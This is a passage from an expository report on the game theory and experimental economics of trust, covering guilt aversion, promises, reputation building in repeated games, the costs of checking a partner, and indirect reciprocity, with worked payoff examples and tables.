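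Confidence did not make trusting profitable in most cases. Given the shares in the table, a first player who trusted lost an average of £1.38 in the gratuitous game and 60p in the kind game, when she could have had £0 by refusing. Trusting paid only in the needy game, where it brought an average gain of 12p and refusing meant a loss of £1.50. First players in that game put the chance that their partners would honour their trust at 32 per cent on average, but 52 per cent of second players did.

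Honouring trust might also correlate with expecting a partner's confidence because someone who intends to honour trust assumes that most people would, and that his partner assumes so too. Bacharach and colleagues argue that such projection should produce the same relationship in every game, whereas the relationship they found varied between games. This counts against the simplest version of the objection. But people might project more in some games than in others, and the researchers did not assign second players' beliefs at random. The data also come from only 40 second players, who made four choices each.

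### Telling players what their partner expects

In 2010, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues published a more direct test. They asked first players what they expected and told each second player his partner's answer. If guilt causes the correlation, second players should be more generous to partners who expect more. Ellingsen and colleagues found almost no such relationship, which suggests that much of the correlation in earlier experiments came from projection.

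This is a serious problem for the claim that most people are guilt-averse, though some people may be. Another motive, reciprocity, has the opposite effect to guilt aversion and makes people return more when less is expected of them. A reciprocal player wants to repay kindness, and trusting him is kinder if the first player expects little in return.

In the running game, she expects him to get 5 − 2τ if she trusts him, and he gets 1 if she doesn't. Economists often measure the kindness of a choice as the amount she expects it to give him minus the average of these two amounts, which is 3 − τ. The kindness of trusting him is then (5 − 2τ) − (3 − τ) = 2 − τ, which falls from 2 when she is sure he will betray her to 1 when she is sure he won't. If some second players respond mainly to guilt and others mainly to reciprocity, their responses can cancel out in the average.

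*Guilt Aversion in (New) Games* (Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval, 2023) cites several experiments in which people dividing money gave less when they thought the recipient expected very little or a great deal than when they thought the expectation was moderate. People seem to care more about letting someone down when they consider that person's expectations reasonable. Because giving rises and then falls as expectations increase, a single correlation between the two would understate the effect of expectations.

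### What second players say they would do

Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disclosure of Belief-Dependent Preferences in a Trust Game*, tried to identify these motives in each person. They recruited 320 students at Bocconi University in Milan, half as second players. Each player received €1 if the first player did not trust the second, and €2 if the first player trusted and the second shared. If the second player kept everything, he received €4 and the first player received nothing.

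In an unpaid questionnaire, each second player imagined that his partner had trusted him and he had taken all €4, then said how much he would give back. He gave 11 answers, one for each probability she might have assigned to his sharing, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. The amount should rise with her expectations if guilt is the stronger motive and fall if reciprocity is. The researchers fitted a model containing both motives to each person's answers.

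| Pattern in the fitted answers | Share of the 160 second players |
|---|---|
| Gives back more the more she expected | 55% |
| Gives back less the more she expected | 16% |
| Falls at first, then rises | 5% |
| Gives back the same positive amount | 9% |
| Gives back nothing | 15% |

Guilt is the most common motive here, but the questionnaire may encourage it. The questions are about money that a person has already taken unfairly, and people may offer more to make up for a wrong they have done than they would have given in the first place. The researchers allowed for this in their model. Respondents also don't have to pay what they say they would offer.

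In half of the sessions, the researchers then showed each second player's completed questionnaire to a first player, and the two played the game together. These second players had known that somebody would see their answers, but not that they would play with that person. Their answers did not differ noticeably from those of second players whose answers stayed private, so there is little sign that they were trying to impress anyone.

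Disclosure made cooperation more common. Among pairs for whom the model made a prediction, the proportion in which the first player trusted and the second shared rose from 11 per cent before disclosure to 25 per cent after it. In the sessions without disclosure, that proportion was 2 per cent in the final round. First players were 50 percentage points more likely to trust a partner whose answers showed strong guilt than one whose answers did not, and those partners were 46 percentage points more likely to share.

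Some of the increase came from first players choosing better whom to trust. After disclosure, 46 per cent of first players trusted and 36 per cent of second players shared. If these choices had been unrelated, both would have happened in about 17 per cent of pairs. The actual figure was 25 per cent, and better choices about whom to trust account for the difference. The rest came from more trust and more sharing overall.

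According to the theory, the second player shares more because he knows that his partner has seen his answers and so expects him to share. But he may also want to live up to what he wrote, especially now that she has read it. Disclosure both changes her expectations and reveals his character to her, so the experiment can't separate guilt from concern for his image.

### Promises and expectations

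In 2006, Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg let second players send a written message before the game. Many promised to cooperate, and the messages increased both trust and cooperation. Second players who thought their partners expected more of them also cooperated more often. Charness and Dufwenberg concluded that a promise works by raising the other person's expectations, which makes the promiser feel guiltier about breaking it.

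But people may also keep promises simply because they made them. In 2008, Christoph Vanberg separated the two explanations by letting pairs exchange messages and then giving some of the decision-makers a new partner, who did not know about the switch. Some decision-makers therefore faced a partner who had high expectations because of someone else's promise, but to whom they had promised nothing themselves.

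Vanberg found that people were more likely to do what they had promised than people who had made no promise, but they did not feel similarly bound by promises that others had made. If expectations were all that mattered, people should have treated a partner who had received a promise from someone else as well as one they had promised themselves. Attanasi and colleagues acknowledge that both Vanberg's results and Ellingsen's cast doubt on the guilt explanation.

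Vanberg's result fits a conduct reward for keeping one's word better than it fits guilt aversion. Expectations could still matter, since a promise may be what makes an expectation seem reasonable. A person who would feel guilty about disappointing hopes he raised himself might not feel responsible for hopes a stranger raised.

### Guilt and a dislike of inequality

A second player may honour trust simply because he dislikes unequal payoffs, regardless of what the first player expects. In the running game, honouring trust gives both players 3, while betrayal gives him 5 and her 0. If his utility falls by β for each unit he is ahead, betrayal is worth 5 − 5β to him, so he honours her trust when β is at least 0.4.

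The two explanations make different predictions if the first player has more to gain. Suppose she received 6 instead of 3 when her trust was honoured, and everything else stayed the same. Betrayal would now disappoint her by 6τ, so a guilt-averse player would honour her trust if θτ were at least one third, half the previous threshold. But honouring it would leave him 3 behind her, so a player who dislikes being behind would be less willing to honour it than before.

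Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, tested opposite predictions of this kind with 128 participants. When the first player's stakes rose, the share of second players who cooperated fell from 44.1 to 20.3 per cent, and the share of first players who trusted fell from 34.4 to 14.1 per cent. Stringhi concludes that a dislike of inequality was the stronger motive in this game. Expectations also fell, which could have weakened guilt, although the method does not rely directly on second players' beliefs about those expectations.

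Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval reached almost the opposite conclusion with a set of three-player games. A first player could give a second player 25 units of money, either her own or a third player's. The second player then either kept 20 and passed on 5 or passed on all 25, and the experimenters doubled whatever he passed on. He could make his choice depend on what one of the other players expected him to do. About 26 per cent of second players were guilt-averse, and fewer than 5 per cent acted on a dislike of inequality.

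The design of the games may explain much of the disagreement. In the three-player games, no choice could make any two players' payoffs equal or change who was richest, so a desire for equality could have little effect on what people chose. In many simple trust games, including the running example, honouring trust gives both players the same payoff. Researchers who use only such games may mistake a desire for equality for guilt, or the reverse.

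In the three-player games, guilt also appeared in cases that Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula excludes. Second players were about as likely to respond to the expectations of someone who had no money at stake as to those of someone who did. Attanasi and colleagues suggest that people care about what others expect them to do, even when the choice affects a third person's payoff. For example, the executor of a will might care about the dead person's wishes.

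### Being seen

People who are trusted are usually also observed, since the first player often finds out what the trusted player did. In 2009, James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim studied the effect of an audience in a game that didn't involve trust. One person divided a sum of money between himself and a recipient, who made no decisions. Sometimes chance set the division instead, and the recipient couldn't tell whether the person or chance had set it.

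When chance was more likely to impose a small gift, more people chose to give exactly that amount, and fewer divided the money equally. Giving that amount let them be selfish while the recipient could blame bad luck. This is good evidence that some people give partly to look fair, because the higher odds changed what a recipient could infer from a small gift but not what the gift was worth.

Steven Tadelis ran a trust game in which the first player could end up with nothing either because the second player betrayed her or because of bad luck. He varied whether she would learn the reason. Second players cooperated more when the first player would find out. First players seemed to anticipate this, since they also trusted more in that case. Tadelis attributes the difference to shame, which depends on other people knowing what you did, rather than to guilt.

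A version of the running game shows why it can matter whether the first player learns the reason for her payoff. Suppose half of second players honour trust, but bad luck wipes out the first player's payoff in one of every five cases where they do. If she gets nothing and doesn't know why, the probability that her partner was honest is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or one sixth. Averaged over good and bad luck, she therefore puts the probability that her partner was honest at about 0.83 if he was, and 0.17 if he betrayed her. The gap is two thirds, whereas it would be 1 if she learned the truth. With an image reward of λ = 2.5, being seen to be honest is worth 2.5 to him when she learns the truth, which is more than the 2 he could gain by betraying her. When she doesn't, it is worth only 1.67, so he betrays her.

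Guilt and shame are not always easy to separate. Battigalli and Dufwenberg also proposed a version of guilt that depends on whether the other person will blame the player for letting her down. A player with that motive would also behave worse when she might attribute the result to bad luck instead of to him.

### Which form of reward fits the evidence

A reward for each round of trust explains these results worst, because it gives the second player no reason to honour trust in a single meeting. In the Oxford experiment, 40 per cent of second players honoured it even though they would not play the same partner again and later partners were not told of their choices.

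A conduct reward fits the evidence best, as long as its size can depend on what the other person expects and whether the player has made a promise. It can explain why an estimated 21 per cent of the Oxford second players would honour trust even if they thought their partner was certain they would not, and why people feel more bound by their own promises than by other people's. It cannot explain Andreoni and Bernheim's results or the effect of exposure in Tadelis's game, which require that at least some people are rewarded for what observers believe.

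Guilt is hardest to distinguish from a wish to keep someone's good opinion. Suppose the first player initially believes that the second will honour her trust with probability τ, and he values her good opinion at λ times that probability. If honouring her trust leaves her opinion unchanged and betrayal reduces it to zero, he honours it when λτ ≥ 2. A guilt-averse player honours it when 3θτ ≥ 2. If λ = 3θ, the two types of second player behave identically for every τ, so an experiment that varies only τ can't distinguish them.

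An experimenter could test whether the second player cares about his partner's opinion of him by ensuring that she never finds out what he chose. If he still honoured trust more often when she expected more, concern for her opinion could not be the reason, though he might still be protecting his opinion of himself.

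## Reputation in repeated games between self-interested players

A second player with no trust term, no sense of guilt and no wish to look good may still honour trust if betrayal would reduce his future payoffs enough. A taxi driver who cares only about money has a reason to take the short route with a regular passenger, even if he takes the long one with a tourist. Except for a few commitment types, every player in this section has λ = 0, so any honesty has to come from an interest in future payoffs.

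### Meeting the same person again

Suppose the same two people play the trust game in every round, and the first player never trusts the second again once he betrays her. With λ = 0, the earlier condition for honouring her trust, δ ≥ 2/(4 + λ), becomes δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 1/2, he does equally well by always honouring her trust, which is worth 3/(1 − δ), or by taking 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

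Her threat is credible because refusing is her best choice after a betrayal. He then expects no more trust whatever he does, so he would betray her again if she trusted him.

Repetition also gives her more reason to find out whether he is honest. In a single meeting, she needs to believe there is at least a one-in-three chance that he will honour her trust. If they will keep meeting and her own δ is 0.9, she can trust him once to find out. If he is honest, she gains 2 in every round, worth 20 in total. If he betrays her, she loses 1 and stops trusting him. So trusting him once is worthwhile if she believes there is more than a 1 in 21 chance that he is honest.

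Game theorists call cooperation of this kind direct reciprocity, because it depends on the same two players meeting again. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the threshold for δ is also 1/2, but both players have to meet it. In the donation game, a player who stops giving saves c now and loses b − c in every later round, so giving requires δ ≥ c/b. With c = 1 and b = 3, a one-in-three chance of another round is enough.

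### The folk theorem and its weakness

The folk theorem, which game theorists knew before anyone published it, generalises this result. If some mixture of the game's outcomes yields a pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than the other could hold them down to, then some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game produces the same payoffs, provided both players are patient enough.

In the trust game, each player can guarantee a payoff of at least 1, so the theorem covers almost any mixture of outcomes that gives both of them more than that. This includes constant honesty, but also an arrangement in which he honours her trust in two of every five rounds and betrays it in the other three, giving her an average of 1.2 and him 4.2. If either of them departs from the pattern, she never trusts him again and both get 1 from then on, so two sufficiently patient players will keep to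 it. It is also an equilibrium for her never to trust him.

The theorem therefore explains how self-interested people can cooperate, but it doesn't predict that they will. It is consistent both with two firms dealing honestly and with one firm exploiting the other. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to allow cooperation in a finite game. The same departure also allows an approximation of any other outcome that gives each player at least what he could secure alone.

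In experiments published in 2011, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette studied which equilibrium people reach. Participants played many repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a different partner and a fixed chance (1/2 or 3/4) of another round. A lone defector got 50 points, a lone cooperator got 12, and two defectors got 25 each. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48.

For each reward, the table gives two thresholds for the chance of another round. Cooperation becomes an equilibrium at the lower threshold. Above the higher one, starting to cooperate is the better choice for a player who thinks her partner is equally likely to always defect or to cooperate until someone defects.

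| Reward for mutual cooperation | Cooperation is an equilibrium | Cooperation is better against an uncertain partner |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

With experience, participants cooperated less where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, but they did not reliably learn to cooperate where it could. Meeting the higher threshold did not guarantee cooperation either. Dal Bó and Fréchette reached the same conclusion in their 2018 survey of similar experiments. People cooperate at high rates only when cooperating remains a good choice despite considerable doubt that the partner will cooperate.

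In the running prisoner's dilemma example, two players who are sure of each other can cooperate if δ is at least 0.5, but a player who gives her partner even odds of cooperating needs δ to be at least 0.6. At δ = 0.55, her doubt is therefore enough that she should defect. The folk theorem does not account for this doubt because in an equilibrium each player already knows the other's plan, whereas real partners have to guess.

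### Mistakes and forgiveness

Permanent punishment works badly when honest conduct can look like betrayal. Suppose the second player sends what he owes by post and one parcel in ten goes missing. When a parcel is lost, the first player gets 0, as she would if he had betrayed her, and she can't tell the difference. If she never forgives, the relationship lasts ten rounds on average, even though he never cheats.

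With δ = 0.9 and no lost parcels, being trusted is worth 20 more to him than never being trusted. With lost parcels and permanent punishment, it is worth 2/(1 − 0.81), or about 10.5. She can do better by refusing him for only two rounds, the shortest punishment that deters him from cheating. Being trusted is then worth about 17.1 to him, and her own benefit from the relationship rises in the same proportion.

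Oddly, she punishes him under this arrangement even though she believes he is innocent. She knows he has no reason to cheat as long as she punishes missing parcels, so she can infer that the post lost this one. But if she let it pass for that reason, he could keep the next one and blame the post.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they then take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3 until another mistake changes the pattern.

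A player can stop this by sometimes cooperating after a defection, a strategy called generous tit-for-tat. She can forgive at most a third of defections before a very patient partner gains by defecting, because a single defection earns the partner an extra 2 now and loses 3 in the next round if she retaliates. Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after a 0 or 1. If both players use it and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then go back to cooperating.

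In an experiment that Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber published in 2012, people seemed to understand the need for leniency. Each choice had a one-in-eight chance of turning into its opposite, and each game continued after a round with probability 7/8. A pair who intended to cooperate would therefore see their first accidental defection after about four rounds on average, halfway through a typical game. The benefit of cooperating ranged from 1.5 to 4 times its cost, and participants cooperated substantially more when the benefit was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. In those games, the successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection, and many of them tried to restore cooperation after punishing.

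Evolution might favour such strategies even if nobody understands them. Nowak's *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) simulated populations whose members played repeated games, copied others with higher payoffs, and occasionally switched to a random strategy. Earlier simulations had mostly produced cooperation only when its benefit was large relative to its cost. In Nowak's simulations, populations of 1,000 players who remembered the last two rounds reached the highest possible average payoff in all 289 games tested, including prisoner's dilemmas and versions of Chicken. The players learned to take turns in games where doing so gave a higher payoff than constant cooperation.

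Population size and the variety of strategies both affected cooperation. In many prisoner's dilemmas, payoffs stayed low in a population of 100 where players rarely switched strategies at random. Nowak's explanation is that reciprocators who meet only cooperators lose nothing by becoming more lenient, so they drift towards cooperating unconditionally, and defectors can then take over. In a large population, frequent random switches keep a mixture of strategies in play and slow this drift. In one donation game where the helper lost 95 per cent as much as the recipient gained, a population of 1,000 cooperated nearly all the time when between 0.5 and 5 per cent of strategy updates were random, but spent more time defecting than cooperating when fewer than 0.01 per cent were.

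This partly answers the complaint that the folk theorem allows almost any outcome, since evolution in these populations selects the efficient ones. But most of the simulations assume that each relationship goes on forever. When the helper gives up 95 per cent of what the recipient gains, even the threat of permanent punishment sustains cooperation only if δ ≥ 0.95, which means an average of at least 20 rounds. Many real relationships are shorter than that. The result also describes a large population over a long time, so it is little help to two people who have just met and distrust each other.

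### Building a reputation before a known last round

If two self-interested players both know which round is the last, cooperation unravels from that round back to the first. Yet people in experiments often cooperate for most of a finite game. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt about the other player can explain this. If there is a small chance that a player is a commitment type, who always follows a fixed strategy, a self-interested player may want to imitate that type. A player's reputation is then the probability that others assign to his being a commitment type.

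Suppose that in a repeated trust game, the second player faces a new first player every round. Each first player sees the second player's whole record and cares only about her own payoff. Some second players always honour trust, and the rest are opportunists.

In the last round every opportunist betrays, so she trusts only if she thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that he is committed.

Suppose that in the second-to-last round only one second player in nine is committed. If all eight opportunists honoured trust, the first player in the last round would learn nothing from it, still see a 1/9 chance of commitment, and refuse to trust. If none of them did, good conduct would prove commitment, so every opportunist would want to fake it. In equilibrium, each opportunist honours trust with probability 1/4, so on average two of the eight do. Adding the committed player makes three out of nine,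 so the chance of honest treatment is 1/3, which is just enough for the current first player to trust. A second player who honours trust is then committed with probability 1/3, which is just enough for the first player in the last round to trust as well.

The same argument works a round earlier if one player in 27 is committed, and so on for earlier rounds. With k rounds left, a prior probability of (1/3)^k that a player is committed is enough for trust. With six rounds left, for example, about one committed player in 729 is enough.

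An opportunist is willing to choose at random only if honouring and betraying are equally good for him. Honouring gives him 2 less now. If the next first player trusts him, he can get 5 instead of 1, a gain of 4. She is also indifferent, so she can trust him half the time, which makes his expected gain 2 (ignoring discounting).

The table shows a ten-round game in which 1 per cent of second players are committed. It applies as long as nobody has refused or betrayed trust.

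| Round | Chance that he is committed | First player trusts | Opportunist honours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1% | Always | Always |
| 6 | 1% | Always | 81% |
| 7 | 1.2% | Half the time | 33% |
| 8 | 3.7% | Half the time | 31% |
| 9 | 11% | Half the time | 25% |
| 10 | 33% | Half the time | Never |

For the first five rounds the opportunist behaves perfectly, but his reputation doesn't improve, because everyone knows an opportunist would behave this way. It starts to improve only when he has enough to gain from betrayal that he might do it, so observers can't learn about his character until then. Over ten rounds he expects to earn 24, compared with 10 if everyone knew he was an opportunist, so doubt about his character more than doubles his expected earnings.

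Kreps and colleagues proved that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where one player might be committed to tit-for-tat, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. With this report's usual payoffs and a 10 per cent chance of tit-for-tat, their formula implies that nobody defects while more than 63 rounds remain, provided no other equilibrium is better for both players. In a game of 1,000 rounds, both players would therefore cooperate for at least the first 937. The formula can overestimate how early defection begins. In one example where the partner certainly plays tit-for-tat, it allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although a rational player would defect only in the last.

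Cooperation survives even if both players know that neither is committed to tit-for-tat, as long as one of them isn't sure that the other knows it. One player then keeps pretending to be committed, and the other pretends to believe it because that gives a higher payoff.

Cooperation also depends on what kind of doubt the players have about each other. Kreps and colleagues also considered players who might simply enjoy cooperating with a cooperator, which resembles having a conduct reward. If each player thinks the other might be like this, they cooperate until near the end in one equilibrium and always defect in another. If one player is known to be selfish and only she is unsure about her partner, both defect throughout. She will certainly defect in the last round, and a partner who enjoys only mutual cooperation has no reason to cooperate with her then, so the game unravels as before.

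### Borrowers and lenders in the laboratory

The most direct tests of this theory in a trust game come from a lending experiment in Camerer and Weigelt's *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (1988). Each borrower faced eight lenders in turn. Most borrowers earned more by defaulting, but a known proportion earned more by repaying. After many repetitions, people played roughly as the theory predicted, except that borrowers repaid more often and for longer than it implied.

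Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for the sessions in which a third of borrowers preferred to repay. A lender got 40 for a repaid loan, lost 100 on a default and got 10 for refusing. An ordinary borrower got 60 for repaying, 150 for defaulting and 10 without a loan. To lend in the last round, a lender needs to be at least 79 per cent sure of repayment. This is far above the one-third threshold in the running game, so a given reputation supports fewer rounds of lending. By the reasoning above, ordinary borrowers should always repay in the first three rounds and begin to default in the fourth.

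Camerer and Weigelt explained the extra repayment by supposing that lenders came to the laboratory with a "homemade" belief that 17 per cent of ordinary borrowers would repay regardless of the payoffs. This belief raises the initial chance that a borrower is reliable from 33 to 44 per cent and delays the first defaults to the fifth round. They got about the same figure when a tenth of borrowers preferred to repay and when none did. People seem to bring such beliefs with them, and the beliefs may well be correct, given the evidence on guilt and promises.

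But the agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Schmidt points out that each estimate used data from only one round. When he fitted several versions of the theory to all the data, including data from a later experiment, the size of the adjustment differed between designs.

That later experiment also produced the most damaging result for the theory. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, obtained results much like Camerer and Weigelt's when they used the same payoffs. They then made default less profitable. Strangely, the theory predicts that this change should make opportunists behave no better and first players trust them less. Suppose the payoff for betrayal in the running game falls from 5 to 4. An opportunist then gives up only 1 by honouring trust, and being trusted next time gains him 3. To keep him indifferent,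 the next first player must trust him a third of the time instead of half. His own chance of honouring trust doesn't change, because it depends on the first player's payoffs.

According to Schmidt, both parts of this prediction failed, and Ochs and Neral report that homemade beliefs can't account for the failure. Their design differed in other ways (a borrower faced the same lender for six rounds, for example), but those differences don't explain why behaviour moved in the opposite direction from the prediction when only the payoff changed. People do seem to protect a good record while it is useful and exploit it near the end, as the theory predicts, but probably not in the way it describes, since few people choose the exact odds that leave someone else indifferent.

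Results for the prisoner's dilemma are similarly mixed. Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it predicted behaviour well. Russell Cooper and colleagues found in 1996 that only about a quarter of their participants individually played as it predicts. Average behaviour can fit the model even when many participants play differently.

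### What a good reputation is worth to a patient player

If the series of first players never ends, the opportunist has no last round in which to exploit his reputation. Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 that a patient enough player can then secure almost the payoff he would get by publicly committing to one course of action, provided that others believe there is some chance, however small, that he is committed to it.

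The proof limits how many first players can refuse to trust him. Suppose everyone can observe whether he was ready to honour trust in each round, even if the first player refused, as when inspectors publish a restaurant's hygiene score whether or not it has customers. A first player refuses only if she thinks the chance that he will behave honestly is below 1/3. A committed player is certain to behave honestly, so if he does so after she refuses, the probability that he is committed more than triples. Starting from 1 per cent, it can more than triple at most four times without exceeding 100 per cent, so at most four first players can refuse him.

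In the worst case he gets 1 for four rounds and 3 in every round after that. His average per round is 2.31 if δ = 0.9 and 2.92 if δ = 0.99, and it approaches 3 as he becomes more patient.

The ordinary trust game doesn't fully meet the proof's condition, because a first player who refuses learns nothing about what the second player would have done. If first players expect opportunists to betray, and fewer than a third of second players are committed, refusing the second player forever is a Nash equilibrium. The ten-round example rules out this equilibrium by requiring that plans make sense even at points that play never reaches. A young tradesman may face the same problem, since customers want to see earlier jobs before they will give him one.

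In 1992, Fudenberg and Levine extended the result to conduct that others observe imperfectly, and to types committed to acting at random. This makes a less honest reputation attractive. First players will trust anyone who honours trust more than a third of the time, so a patient player would most like to be known for honouring it only slightly more often than that. His average payoff would be nearly (3 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 4.33.

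### Why reputations wear away

When others see only the results of a player's conduct, one bad result need not ruin his reputation. Schmidt modelled this by giving every choice a small chance of being replaced by a random one. If that chance is 10 per cent, a committed player appears to betray 5 per cent of the time. If an opportunist appears to betray half the time, one apparent betrayal lowers people's estimate of the chance that a player is committed from 90 per cent to 47, or from 50 per cent to 9. In the running game, the player who started at 90 per cent would probably still find someone to trust him. Similarly, when a payment is late, a bank sends a reminder to a customer who has always paid on time and a debt collector to one who hasn't.

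This leniency gives him an incentive to cheat occasionally. Suppose honest conduct produces a good result 90 per cent of the time and betrayal only 10 per cent. A player committed to honesty then produces good results 90 per cent of the time, and an opportunist who betrays in one round out of ten produces them 82 per cent of the time. Suppose also that people know these figures and are initially 90 per cent sure that he is committed. One bad result reduces their confidence only to 83 per cent. But after 100 rounds with 82 good results it falls to 32 per cent, and after 200 rounds at the same rate it is about 2 per cent.

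Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that false reputations for commitment are temporary under general conditions. Suppose a player who isn't committed imitates conduct he would not choose in a single round, and others observe it publicly but imperfectly. They eventually become almost certain that he isn't committed. If they were instead sure that he was, they would blame every bad result on luck. He would then have no reason to behave well, and his results would show that he wasn't committed.

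This doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Levine's bound, which concerns his total payoff as seen from the start of the game. He can be trusted for a very long time before he loses his reputation, and discounting makes the rounds after that count for little. Once people know he is self-interested, the folk theorem applies, and he may still honour trust because future dealings depend on it. But people no longer believe he would honour it without that incentive.

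A reputation can therefore last only if something keeps renewing other players' uncertainty about the player who holds it. For instance, if a restaurant may change owners without its customers knowing, they can never be certain what the current owner is like. This gives a new owner a reason to keep proving himself, and a careless owner can't rely on the old record for long.

### Trust as less checking

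The models so far assume that a player sees the other's conduct, or its results, at no cost. But checking can be costly, as when an employer pays an auditor to review expense claims. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions*, use this cost to separate trust from cooperation. They measure trust by how often a player chooses not to check, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw trust as a way to avoid working out every possible risk.

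Their trusting strategy begins as tit-for-tat and checks the partner's move in every round, which reduces its own payoff. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by enough, the strategy cooperates without checking in most rounds and checks at random in the others. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

Checking less often can raise payoffs a lot. In their units, each player gets 1 per round from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. Suppose a game lasts 50 rounds, each check lowers the checker's payoff by 0.25, and the strategy checks for three rounds and then a quarter of the time. Two players using it each net about 0.93 per round, compared with 0.75 for two tit-for-tat players who check every round.

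In Perret and colleagues' simulations, tit-for-tat became much rarer when checking on a partner reduced a player's payoff, and trusting strategies often replaced it. Adding trusting strategies raised cooperation most where the temptation to defect was strong, and least in games where players mainly want to match each other's choices. These strategies also did well when players sometimes defected by mistake, because a player who isn't checking doesn't retaliate for a defection she doesn't see. This benefits the partner she trusts, whose mistake doesn't set off a cycle of retaliation.

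The same inattention protects him if he cheats on purpose. Perret and colleagues included a strategy that cooperates until it has won the partner's trust and then always defects. If the partner checks in a quarter of rounds, the strategy can exploit her for about four rounds, counting the one in which she finds out. In a 50-round game, this earns less than cooperating, even when each successful defection yields twice the payoff of cooperation. But by Perret and colleagues' payoff formulas, exploiting the partner becomes more profitable than cooperating if she checks less than about 3.5 per cent of the time. Cooperation still increased in the simulations that included this strategy.

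The running game shows how much checking a self-interested second player requires. Suppose the first player can learn about a betrayal only by checking, which she does in a random fraction p of rounds, and that she never trusts him again if she catches him. Betraying her gains him 2 and risks future trust worth 2δ/(1 − δ), so he honours her trust if p × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means

p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

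She needs to check only one round in nine at δ = 0.9, but every round at δ = 0.5, the threshold derived at the start of this section. She can check least often with partners who expect a long future with her.

How much a player should check her partner's conduct also depends on the stakes. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, used an earlier version of the model and found that trusting strategies do best in long relationships of intermediate importance. Their motivating examples were online sales agents and virtual assistants, whose conduct is often hard for users to verify. When the stakes are high, a player saves relatively little by skipping a check, so she has less reason to skip it.

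A sudden rise in the stakes is the most dangerous case for someone who has stopped checking. At δ = 0.9, the second player's future with her is worth 18. If betraying her on one unusual deal would gain him 6 instead of the usual 2, she needs to check that deal with probability 1/3. If he could gain more than 18, he would betray her even if he knew she would check.

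## Cooperation through the judgements of third parties

A taxi driver can take the long route with a tourist because that tourist will never hire him again. But if other tourists hear about it and choose a different driver, he has a reason to be honest even with people he meets only once. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity, because the people who reward or punish him are not the people he dealt with. Third parties have to find out what he did and judge it, which can be difficult, since a person who refuses to help a cheat could deserve either blame or approval.

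### How often donors must know a reputation

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published the best-known model of indirect reciprocity in 1998. It uses the donation game, here with c = 1 and b = 3 as before. Players act as donor and recipient equally often but with different partners, so nobody can repay a favour directly. Players get a good reputation if they help and a bad one if they refuse. A donor knows the recipient's reputation with probability q. Suppose nearly all donors help unless they know that this reputation is bad.

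A player who always helps receives 3 whenever she is the recipient and pays 1 whenever she is the donor, so she earns b − c = 2 from one turn in each role. A player who never helps pays nothing, but he gets help only from donors who don't know his reputation, so he earns (1 − q)b. Helping is more profitable if

b − c > (1 − q)b,

which simplifies to q > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, donors must know the recipient's reputation more than a third of the time. If q is one half, the player who never helps earns 1.5, less than the helper's 2. If q is 0.2, he earns 2.4.

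When the same two people played the donation game repeatedly, giving required δ ≥ c/b, where δ is the chance that the old partner returns. The condition here has the same form, but δ is now the chance that a new partner knows the player's record.

Mistakes make the condition slightly harder to meet. Jiang, Wang and colleagues' *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) models donors who always know the recipient's reputation, but an attempt to help fails with probability u_c and an observer records the wrong reputation with probability u_a. In the ordinary donation game, donors who help only recipients with good reputations can keep out players who never help if (1 − u_c)(1 − 2u_a) > c/b. With both error rates at 2 per cent, the left side is about 0.94, far above one third.

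Observers may also fail to see what a donor did. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) examines this among other gaps in information. Missed observations do less damage to cooperation if observers who miss an action keep their previous opinion, because someone who always refuses to help will eventually be seen refusing. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (Lee, Murase and Baek, 2021) found that, in a model with graded reputations, missed observations mainly changed how quickly the population settled down. The delay could still matter if a player is impatient, because a later loss of reputation may not deter him.

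### How observers judge a refusal

In Nowak and Sigmund's model, observers look only at whether the donor helped. Under this assessment rule, known as image scoring, they judge a refusal as bad even if the recipient has never helped anyone. Under other rules, observers also consider the recipient's reputation. The table gives the donor's new reputation under four rules that Murase and Hilbe compare in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024).

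| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

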